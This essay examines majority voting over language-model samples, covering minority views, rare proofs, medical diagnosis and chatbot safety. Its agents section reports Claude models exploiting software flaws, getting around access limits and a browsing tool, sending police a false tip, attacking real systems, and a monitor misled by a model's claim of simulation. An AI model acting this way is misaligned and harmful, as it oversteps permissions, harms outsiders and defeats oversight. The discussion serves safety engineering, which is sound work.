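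Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that changing the prompt can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The system then draws one joke at random, weighted by those probabilities. An operator who then held a vote over several drawn jokes would undo much of the method's effect.

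### Who stops seeing a minority view

Ahmed and Elafifi warn that on questions where reasonable people differ, a vote "systematically discards the minority view" "without any signal that a choice was made". Their own models' answers varied so little that the vote changed few of them, but they attribute this to the particular models they used. They advise operators to expect the method to discard minority answers when samples do differ.

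Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model a contested question on which 70% of its answers favour one position and 30% favour the other.

| What each person receives | People who see the minority position |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 300 |
| Winner of a vote of 5 | 163 |
| Winner of a vote of 25 | 17 |

No one in this example can notice the change, because each person sees one answer either way. The loss is visible only when all 1,000 answers are compared, so a test that scores answers one at a time can't detect it. Scores on such a test may even rise. In a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites, AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

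Giving each person a single random sample isn't a good way to protect minority views either. If 700 people get the majority position and 300 get the minority one, nobody sees both. An answer that explains both positions would serve all of them better. If a model usually writes such balanced answers and only occasionally argues for one side, voting would help by filtering out the one-sided answers. The operator can check whether this is the case by reading some of the losing samples. A voting system already has those samples, so it could also tell the user that some answers took another view.

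The split among a model's samples also does not measure how many people hold each view. The models that Jang, Kim and Lee tested gave one option almost every time when their answers should have been evenly spread. If experts were evenly divided, a model could produce 97 samples for one side and three for the other. It might also give the more popular view in only a minority of samples. A vote among the samples would then entrench a leaning of the model that nobody chose.

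### How rare were the successful proofs?

Voting doesn't necessarily discard new ideas, because an idea can be new to people and still be common among a model's samples. For example, a proof that no human has written might appear in nine out of ten of a capable model's attempts, and a vote would keep it. The mathematical results of 2026 are the best place to look for evidence, because the proofs are new and computers have checked many of them.

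In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups and said that it had given its model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). That is a success rate of about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 63% of the 372 as complete solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases, so the rate for complete solutions is about 6%. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers" and expects mathematicians who understood them to find many new uses for them.

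Like an average rate of harm, a success rate of 9.3% across problems doesn't show how often the model solves any one problem. It might solve the same 372 of the 4,000 problems every time, or it might have a 9.3% chance of solving each one. Another run would distinguish these cases, because with a 9.3% chance at each, the model would solve only about 35 of the original 372 again, along with about 337 others.

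Voting over repeated attempts would lose no solutions if the model always solves the same 372 problems. It would lose nearly all of them if the model instead has a 9.3% chance of solving each problem, because more than 90% of the attempts would fail. If most of the failed attempts ended with a similar admission of failure, a similarity vote would return that admission as the most typical answer, even when one of the samples was a valid proof.

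OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show how many of its mathematical proofs depended on picking one success out of thousands of tries. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average computation was about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. This suggests that many of the proofs didn't depend on such selection. But Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

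According to a report that circulated earlier in the year, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a question in geometry, in about 48% of its attempts. MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats the figure but traces it only to online commentary. If the figure is right, the model succeeded about as often as it failed, and a vote would have had a fair chance of keeping the successful answer.

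OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten results it announced in August. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that the company didn't say how many other problems had cost as much without being solved.

### Ten thousand agents are not ten thousand samples

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even if the motion starts smoothly. About 10,000 copies of a model worked on it for 88 hours and produced one proof that the equations can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars". The single proof does not necessarily mean that one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, so this may not be a good example of a rare success.

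OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a different process, in which agents worked in groups and could message others in the same group. Some groups tried to prove that the flow stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on.

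OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used its coding agent Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and passed them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such help. By the end, the agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent.

The agents were therefore more like a large research institute than like independent samples, so dividing one proof by 10,000 agents doesn't give a meaningful success rate. OpenAI doesn't report how many agents or groups had the decisive idea, or whether it looked unusual when it first appeared. The idea may have been rare, or it may have been an obvious next step once the agents had the Euler solution.

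The related human work did not depend on a lucky draw either. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent almost a year on similar problems, with heavy use of AI from Anthropic and OpenAI, before a breakthrough in August.

To get new ideas from a model, OpenAI deliberately sent groups of agents in different directions, kept what was useful and had a computer check the final result. Its account doesn't mention choosing the approach that most agents favoured. A vote at the start would have divided the work poorly, because every group would have taken the same approach.

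### Why a proof checker needs only one success

Lean, the language that OpenAI used for its formal proofs, lets a computer check every step of an argument. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verify it. The checker accepts a valid proof whether one agent or 10,000 produced it, so failed attempts add to the computation a search requires but don't make its result less reliable.

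A less reliable check loses this advantage as right answers become rarer. Let p be the share of attempts that are right and f the share of wrong attempts that the check mistakenly accepts. If the check accepts every right attempt, then:

share of accepted attempts that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Wrong attempts accepted | Accepted attempts that are right, if 1 in 10 succeeds | Accepted attempts that are right, if 1 in 1,000 succeeds |
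|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% |
| 1% | 92% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% | 1% |

A reviewer who catches 99% of wrong proofs is very useful when one attempt in ten succeeds. When only one in 1,000 succeeds, ten out of every eleven proofs the reviewer accepts are wrong. As a rule of thumb, most accepted answers will be wrong unless the check accepts wrong answers less often than the model produces right ones. Proof-checking software essentially never accepts a wrong proof, so it can pick out a correct one however rare it is.

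People still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, because a checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Confirming the statement takes much less work than checking the proof, and people need to do it only once per problem, however many attempts the model makes.

When no formal proof exists, experts usually review the work instead, but their review can go wrong even in mathematics. In February, OpenAI (2026) published its model's attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI first thought the attempt at the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. After expert feedback, it judged at least five of the others very likely to be right. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the 372 results in the October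 release had a complete Lean proof by October 10. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

Expert review is also slow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of unsolved problems includes only problems whose solutions a program can check, because judging papers by hand takes a lot of work and experts make mistakes. Its first set leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where Epoch AI found the most such problems. The need for automatic checking thus influences which discoveries people ask a model to make.

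Other fields vary in how well they can check ideas. Programmers can run a test suite in seconds, though it may miss errors. Chemists can test a compound, but each test takes time and money, so they can't try 10,000 candidates as easily as a mathematician can. For a business plan or a political proposal, the only test may be to carry it out. Someone then has to choose by judgement, and the table shows how good that judgement would have to be to find one excellent idea among a thousand.

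Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't assess an unfinished idea. OpenAI used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and choosing them also required judgement. An unusual idea could have been lost at that stage without anyone knowing.

### Whether rare answers are better

An unusual answer may be original or just bad. To find out which is more common, researchers could collect many answers to each prompt in a set, sort them by how rare their main idea is, and have experts rate their originality and quality without knowing which are rare. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the kinds of advice and ideas people ask chatbots for.

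The available evidence is indirect but suggests that rare answers are somewhat worse on average. In the run with Qwen, the typical answer that Ahmed and Elafifi selected from 64 samples scored 0.24 points higher than a single sample, with an error range of 0.05 to 0.44. If unusual answers had been as good as typical ones, choosing the typical answer would not have raised the score. Their experiments with temperature and the raw model also suggest this, since both produced more varied answers and lower scores.

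But the judge that gave these scores, GPT-4o-mini, may share the typicality bias. If human raters prefer familiar text and developers train models on their ratings, the judge could mark down an answer for being unusual. Ahmed and Elafifi scored 100 open-ended answers themselves without seeing the judge's scores, and their ranking largely agreed with the judge's (a correlation of 0.79). This agreement makes gross errors by the judge less likely but doesn't rule out the bias, because people have it too.

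Schaeffer and colleagues counted rare metaphors but did not rate them, so their work can't show whether comparing time to a pickpocket is better than comparing it to a river. Many of the rarest comparisons came from answers that listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons they found never appeared in an answer that gave only one. The models could produce these ideas but seldom used them when giving a single metaphor, which may reflect a sound judgement of quality or just a habit from training.

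Developers who want to keep rare answers select for quality as well as rarity. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two training methods that do this. DivPO preserves answers that are both rare and of high quality, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise together with usefulness. Both need a separate measure of quality, and the accuracy of that measure limits how well they work.

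Rare answers can be valuable even when their average is low, because the value of a search for new ideas depends on the best one found. Suppose a typical research proposal is worth 5 points. Of 50 unusual proposals, 49 are worth nothing and one is worth 100, so the unusual ones average 2. Someone who will act on a single proposal without testing it is better off with the typical one. A laboratory that can test all 50 unusual proposals will find the one worth 100, but choosing by vote would have discarded it untested.

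## Choosing for a given deployment

A laboratory that can test 50 proposals and a person who must act on one of them need different rules, even if both use the same model. Five questions about a deployment decide most of the choice:

- How bad is the worst rare answer?
- How valuable is the best rare answer?
- Can anyone check an answer before using it?
- Can anyone undo what the answer leads to?
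- How often will people use the system?

An operator who can put even rough prices on the rare answers can calculate whether a vote is worth having:

gain per answer = (fall in the chance of harm × cost of the harm) − (fall in the chance of an excellent answer × its extra value) − cost of the extra samples

Suppose a firm uses a model to draft replies to complaints. Each sample has a 0.1% chance of containing a promise that costs the firm $5,000, and a 1% chance of containing an unusually good argument that saves it an extra $100. If all ordinary replies count as the same answer, a vote among five samples cuts both chances to nearly zero, and the four extra samples cost 8 cents. Voting then gains the firm an average of $5.00 − $1.00 − $0.08, or $3.92, per reply. If the good argument saves $1,000 instead, voting loses an average of $5.08 per reply.

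These amounts change if someone checks the drafts or if the firm can undo a mistake. If an employee reads every draft and strikes out bad promises, a bad draft wastes only the employee's time, and the firm may do better by showing the employee several different drafts. A bad promise also costs less than $5,000 if the firm can withdraw it the next day.

Volume multiplies every term of the formula equally, so heavy use does not by itself make a vote more worthwhile. It does spread the cost of building a verifier over more answers. With enough answers, even a small chance of disaster per answer becomes a near certainty, so a firm that one disaster would bankrupt cannot rely on a good average.

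| Deployment | Worst rare answer | Best rare answer | Check before use | Undo | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long automated task | Ruins the whole task | No better than the usual one | Sometimes, by a program | Hard once later steps build on it | Up to millions of steps per task |
| Agent on real systems | Damages other people's systems | Saves some time | Partly, by fixed permissions | Often impossible | Many actions per task |
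| Medical diagnosis | Leads to needless treatment | Finds a rare disease in time | Yes, by a medical test | Depends on the treatment | A few questions per patient |
| Public chat | Encourages someone to self-harm | Offers a new idea or a minority view | Only by an automatic screen | No | Millions of answers a day |

### A million steps without a mistake

A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one, and about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. An operator would need about 23,000 attempts at the longer task to get a single flawless solution, so voting on complete solutions would hardly help, and voting on each step works much better.

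Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Even a model that averages one error per 1,000 moves has less than a one in 10⁴⁵⁵ chance of making them all correctly.

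Their system makes a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the position it leads to, which go into the next prompt.

For each move, the system draws samples until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, three matching answers settle the move at once, but after a 2–1 split the leader needs two more votes in a row to win 4–1. If the right answer has a probability of p and only one wrong answer competes with it, then:

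chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The chance of a flawless solution is this figure raised to the power of the number of moves. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives:

| Errors per sample | No vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 99% |

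Even a model that gets one move in ten wrong would have a 98% chance of success if the vote required a lead of eight. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs a slightly larger lead. With a lead of three and 1% errors, the vote takes about 3.06 samples per move, or roughly three times the computation of a single attempt.

Before counting the votes, the system discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and draws a replacement. Many systems would try to repair the format, but Meyerson and colleagues discard these responses because they often come from confused reasoning. The error rate was around one in 1,000 for short responses but rose to around one in ten beyond about 700 tokens.

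This filter discards about nine correct long responses for every incorrect one. That does no harm here, because the replacement will almost certainly contain the same correct move. On a hard problem that only a long and unusual argument can solve, the same filter could discard the only correct answer.

Discarding also reduced how often the first two votes on a move were both wrong. Such pairs are dangerous because a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest, for no apparent reason.

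With k = 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The task suits voting unusually well because the strategy allows only one right move at each point, the answers are short enough for a program to count exact matches, and an original move can't be better than the usual one. Meyerson and colleagues state the main condition: the right answer must be likely, and no wrong answer can be more likely. They also distinguish execution from insight. Because the prompt contained the strategy, the experiment tested whether a model can follow a plan a million times, not whether a vote would pick out a good plan.

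A single step on which the model is usually wrong can still make the whole task fail. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a step, sampling until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of five lowers that to 12%. For such steps, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples.

A short program can also solve this puzzle, as they acknowledge, or check each move. An operator with such a check should use it instead of voting, drawing samples until one passes. At a 1% error rate, this takes 1.01 samples per move on average, about a third as many as the vote. Voting at every step is better for long routine work that can't be checked this way, such as copying details from thousands of differently worded invoices.

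A step that takes unusually many votes is a sign of trouble in the logs. If every step had a 1% error rate, fewer than one in a million would need more than nine votes. One move in the experiment took 18 rounds, which suggests that the model's answers were close to evenly split on that move. An operator can set a limit and have the system stop for help when a step exceeds it. The limit doesn't catch a step where the model is nearly always wrong, because the wrong answer wins 3–0. That error shows up only later, for example as an invoice total that doesn't match the payment.

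### Agents whose usual action is harmful

An agent that sends emails, edits databases or fills in web forms also works in steps, but few of its steps have a single right answer and some can't be undone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a browsing tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

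A vote would have prevented these actions only if they were uncommon among the model's samples at that point in the task. It's unclear whether they were, because Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

The best-known case may not have been rare for its prompt. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. But Anthropic admits in its report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent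 Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Under those instructions, filling in a form could well be the typical action on a page that has one. If so, voting would have selected the tip too, while a ban on submitting forms would have stopped it.

Anthropic has published better evidence about some more serious incidents. In September, it analysed four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during security exercises, because a configuration error had left the exercises connected to the internet. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe, and the four incidents involved seven runs, so by that count the behaviour looks very rare.

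The harmful action was common in the situation that produced it. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. If all harmful runs count as one answer and all harmless runs as another, a majority vote over five runs would raise the rate of harm from 80% to 94% for Mythos 5 and lower it from 30% to 16% for the newer models. Anthropic treats these rates with caution because, before doing harm, the models correctly stated that they were in a simulation.

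In one of the real incidents, an unreleased model stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, most of the reruns continued the attack, so a vote among the runs would probably have discarded the one that stopped.

The rate of harm can also change during a run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%) of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious of those runs in a simulation, starting just before the model attacked an outsider's software project. They edited the model's summary of its progress to include up to 16 pieces of evidence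 that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample.

A vote among complete runs would therefore probably have favoured acceptable behaviour, while a vote at the last step before the harm would have been unanimous for the attack. But an operator can't hold a vote among complete runs on real systems, because each run would already have acted. If each run has a 30% chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one of five live runs does harm is 83%. The agent has to propose its actions and wait for the vote before carrying any of them out.

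Clear instructions reduced harm more than a vote could have. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued the attack in only three of 25 samples (12%). At that rate, a vote becomes useful, and a vote of five would cut harm to about 1.4%.

Asking the model a separate question also revealed information that more samples of its next action would not. With enough of the added evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside the test, yet it still attacked when it resumed the task. The operator could therefore ask a fresh copy of the model about the proposed action and give it the list of what the agent may do. Leaving out the agent's reasoning is safer. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read that reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that everything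 was simulated.

The suitable rule is a vote with abstention, combined with permissions that no vote can override. A single sample is enough for an action that is easy to reverse, such as opening a file. For an action that is hard to reverse, the system can draw five proposals, act only if all five agree, and otherwise ask a person. If each proposal has a 30% chance of being harmful, all five are harmful only 0.24% of the time. At 80%, the figure is 33%, and if the model always proposes the harmful action, only the permissions give any protection. Anthropic's new blocking tool stopped every case in the company's October report, according to Rijo, although the company already knew of those cases when it tested the tool.

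If one action in 20 is hard to reverse, sampling five proposals for each of those and one for each of the rest takes only 1.2 times as many samples as sampling one for every action. A unanimous vote for an action that the permissions then block is the log entry to watch for, because it means that the harmful action is the model's usual choice and more votes won't help. If people approve nearly every action on which the system abstained, the abstention rule is too strict or counts equivalent actions as different.

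### The common disease wins the vote

When a patient has a headache and a fever, a common illness is nearly always the best guess, and a vote will return it. But a few patients with these symptoms have a rare and dangerous disease. *Decoding Rarity* (2025) warns that general training text contains little about rare diseases, so models may connect them with the wrong symptoms. A model might therefore suggest the rare disease less often than patients have it.

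There is little direct evidence on voting and rare diseases. The closest is *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, which tested three early chatbots on difficult cases with several prompts. Voting across the prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy from 47% to 50%, left ChatGPT-3.5 at 43% and lowered Google's Bard from 47% to 43%. These percentages fit a set of 30 cases, so each change was probably a single case. With voting, all three chatbots correctly diagnosed every case of the kind that doctors rarely misdiagnose and made errors only on the harder ones.

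Results for newer models are also mixed. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* reports that a vote of ten raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 46 to 52 correct diagnoses out of 94. Three other models didn't change significantly, and the most accurate of them, Gemini 3 Pro, went from 70 to 68 with 20 votes. These totals don't separate rare diseases from common ones.

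An example with invented numbers shows what such totals can hide. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same symptoms. Of these, 970 have an illness that clears up by itself, and 30 have a rare disease that is fatal without treatment. The model's samples match these frequencies, so 97% name the common illness and 3% the rare disease.

| What the doctor receives | Patients with the right diagnosis | Rare cases found |
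|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 942 | about 1 of 30 |
| Winner of a vote of 25 | 970 | 0 of 30 |
| Both diseases, followed by a perfect test | 1,000 | 30 of 30 |

The vote gives the most accurate single answer but misses everyone who needs treatment. A random sample is hardly better, because it names the rare disease for about 30 patients chosen by chance, and only about one of them has it. Using the list finds all 30 cases but requires 1,000 tests, or about 33 per case. That is clearly worthwhile for a cheap blood test and a fatal disease, but it may not be for a risky biopsy.

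More information about a patient doesn't necessarily make the vote safe. If a patient also has a symptom that is 20 times as frequent in the rare disease as in the common illness, the chance of the rare disease rises from 3% to 38%. The common illness is still more likely and would usually win the vote, even though few doctors would send home a patient with a 38% chance of a fatal disease.

Agreement among the samples isn't reassuring either. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for doctors, recommends submitting the same prompt three to five times, finding the majority answer and checking it against guidelines and expert judgement. In its example, four of five runs rate a heart patient as high risk, which it treats as grounds for more confidence. It also warns that a consensus may reflect the model's bias. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, all five samples would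 agree on the wrong diagnosis for about 26 of the 30 people with the rare disease.

A list of differing answers therefore suits diagnosis better than a vote. Repeated sampling is an inefficient way to produce that list. If the model gives a diagnosis 3% of the time, five samples have only a 14% chance of including it, and a 95% chance takes 99 samples. Asking the model to list possible diagnoses, including dangerous ones that a test could rule out, takes one somewhat longer answer.

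Using several models costs more but may add diseases that a single model would never suggest. *RareLens* (2026) compares several models' ranked lists for the same patient and records how many different diagnoses they put first and how many models support the same one. A doctor could use both figures, since a disease that only one model lists may still be worth testing for.

A hospital that already uses votes can count the different answers in each vote. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* reports five-sample votes on 7,200 multiple-choice medical questions. Votes contained an average of 2.91 different answers when the winning answer was wrong and 2.25 when it was right. The two groups overlap heavily, so the count can help decide which cases to review first but can't rule out an error in any one case.

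The confirmed diagnosis is a better guide. If it is often among the answers that lost the vote, the hospital should have shown doctors a list. When doctors ignore most of a list's entries or order many tests that almost never find anything, that is a sign that the list is too long or was the wrong choice.

### One in a million, every day

Suppose one in a million of a public chatbot's answers encourages someone to hurt themselves. With a million queries a day, the chatbot gives about one such answer a day, and the chance of a week without one is less than one in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the operator would need about three million test answers with no harmful ones among them.

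Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to anticipate such harm with less testing. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows, so they can extend the trend to larger sets. For a simplified example, suppose the highest probability is one in 10,000 among 100 queries and one in 1,000 among 10,000 queries. If the trend continues, it will be one in 100 among a million queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

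A forecast like this also helps an operator decide whether to use voting. If even the worst query at full volume would have a harm probability far below one half, voting can remove nearly all the harm. Suppose every query had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the vote counted all harmless answers as the same. At a million queries a day, a vote among three answers would then produce a harmful answer about once in 900 years. Voting would not help with queries that nearly always get a harmful answer.

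Even in the best case, a vote of three requires two million extra answers a day to prevent one harmful answer. At a tenth of a cent per answer, the extra answers cost $2,000 a day. That is far too much to spend on preventing a rude joke and very little to spend on preventing a death, though the same money may buy better protection elsewhere.

Suppose a safety check costs a tenth as much as an answer, catches 99% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it would cost $100 and flag about 1,000 harmless answers, and it would miss a harmful one about every 100 days. It could also catch harmful answers that are typical for their prompt. Real checks may miss more, especially if someone is trying to get around them, so the operator has to measure these rates on real traffic.

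For most conversations, the best rule is a single sample with a check on the finished answer, because it preserves the variety of ideas and views that different users receive and takes little computation. Questions about drug doses, self-harm and similar subjects also justify a vote with abstention. If these make up 2% of queries, a vote among five answers on each increases the total number of answers the system generates by 8%.

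A vote also protects against people who repeat a request until they get a harmful answer. If one sample in 1,000 is harmful, a user who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer. With a vote among three samples, the chance falls to 0.3%. But a user can reword the request, and some wordings make the harmful answer common.

When a user reports a harmful answer, the operator can check whether the rule was wrong by running the same conversation another 20 times in private. If nearly all the new answers are harmless, a vote would probably have prevented the harm, and similar questions should go to one. If most of them are harmful, the operator needs to block the request or change the model. For questions that already go to a vote, a user who repeatedly asks for a different answer and keeps getting the same one is a warning sign.
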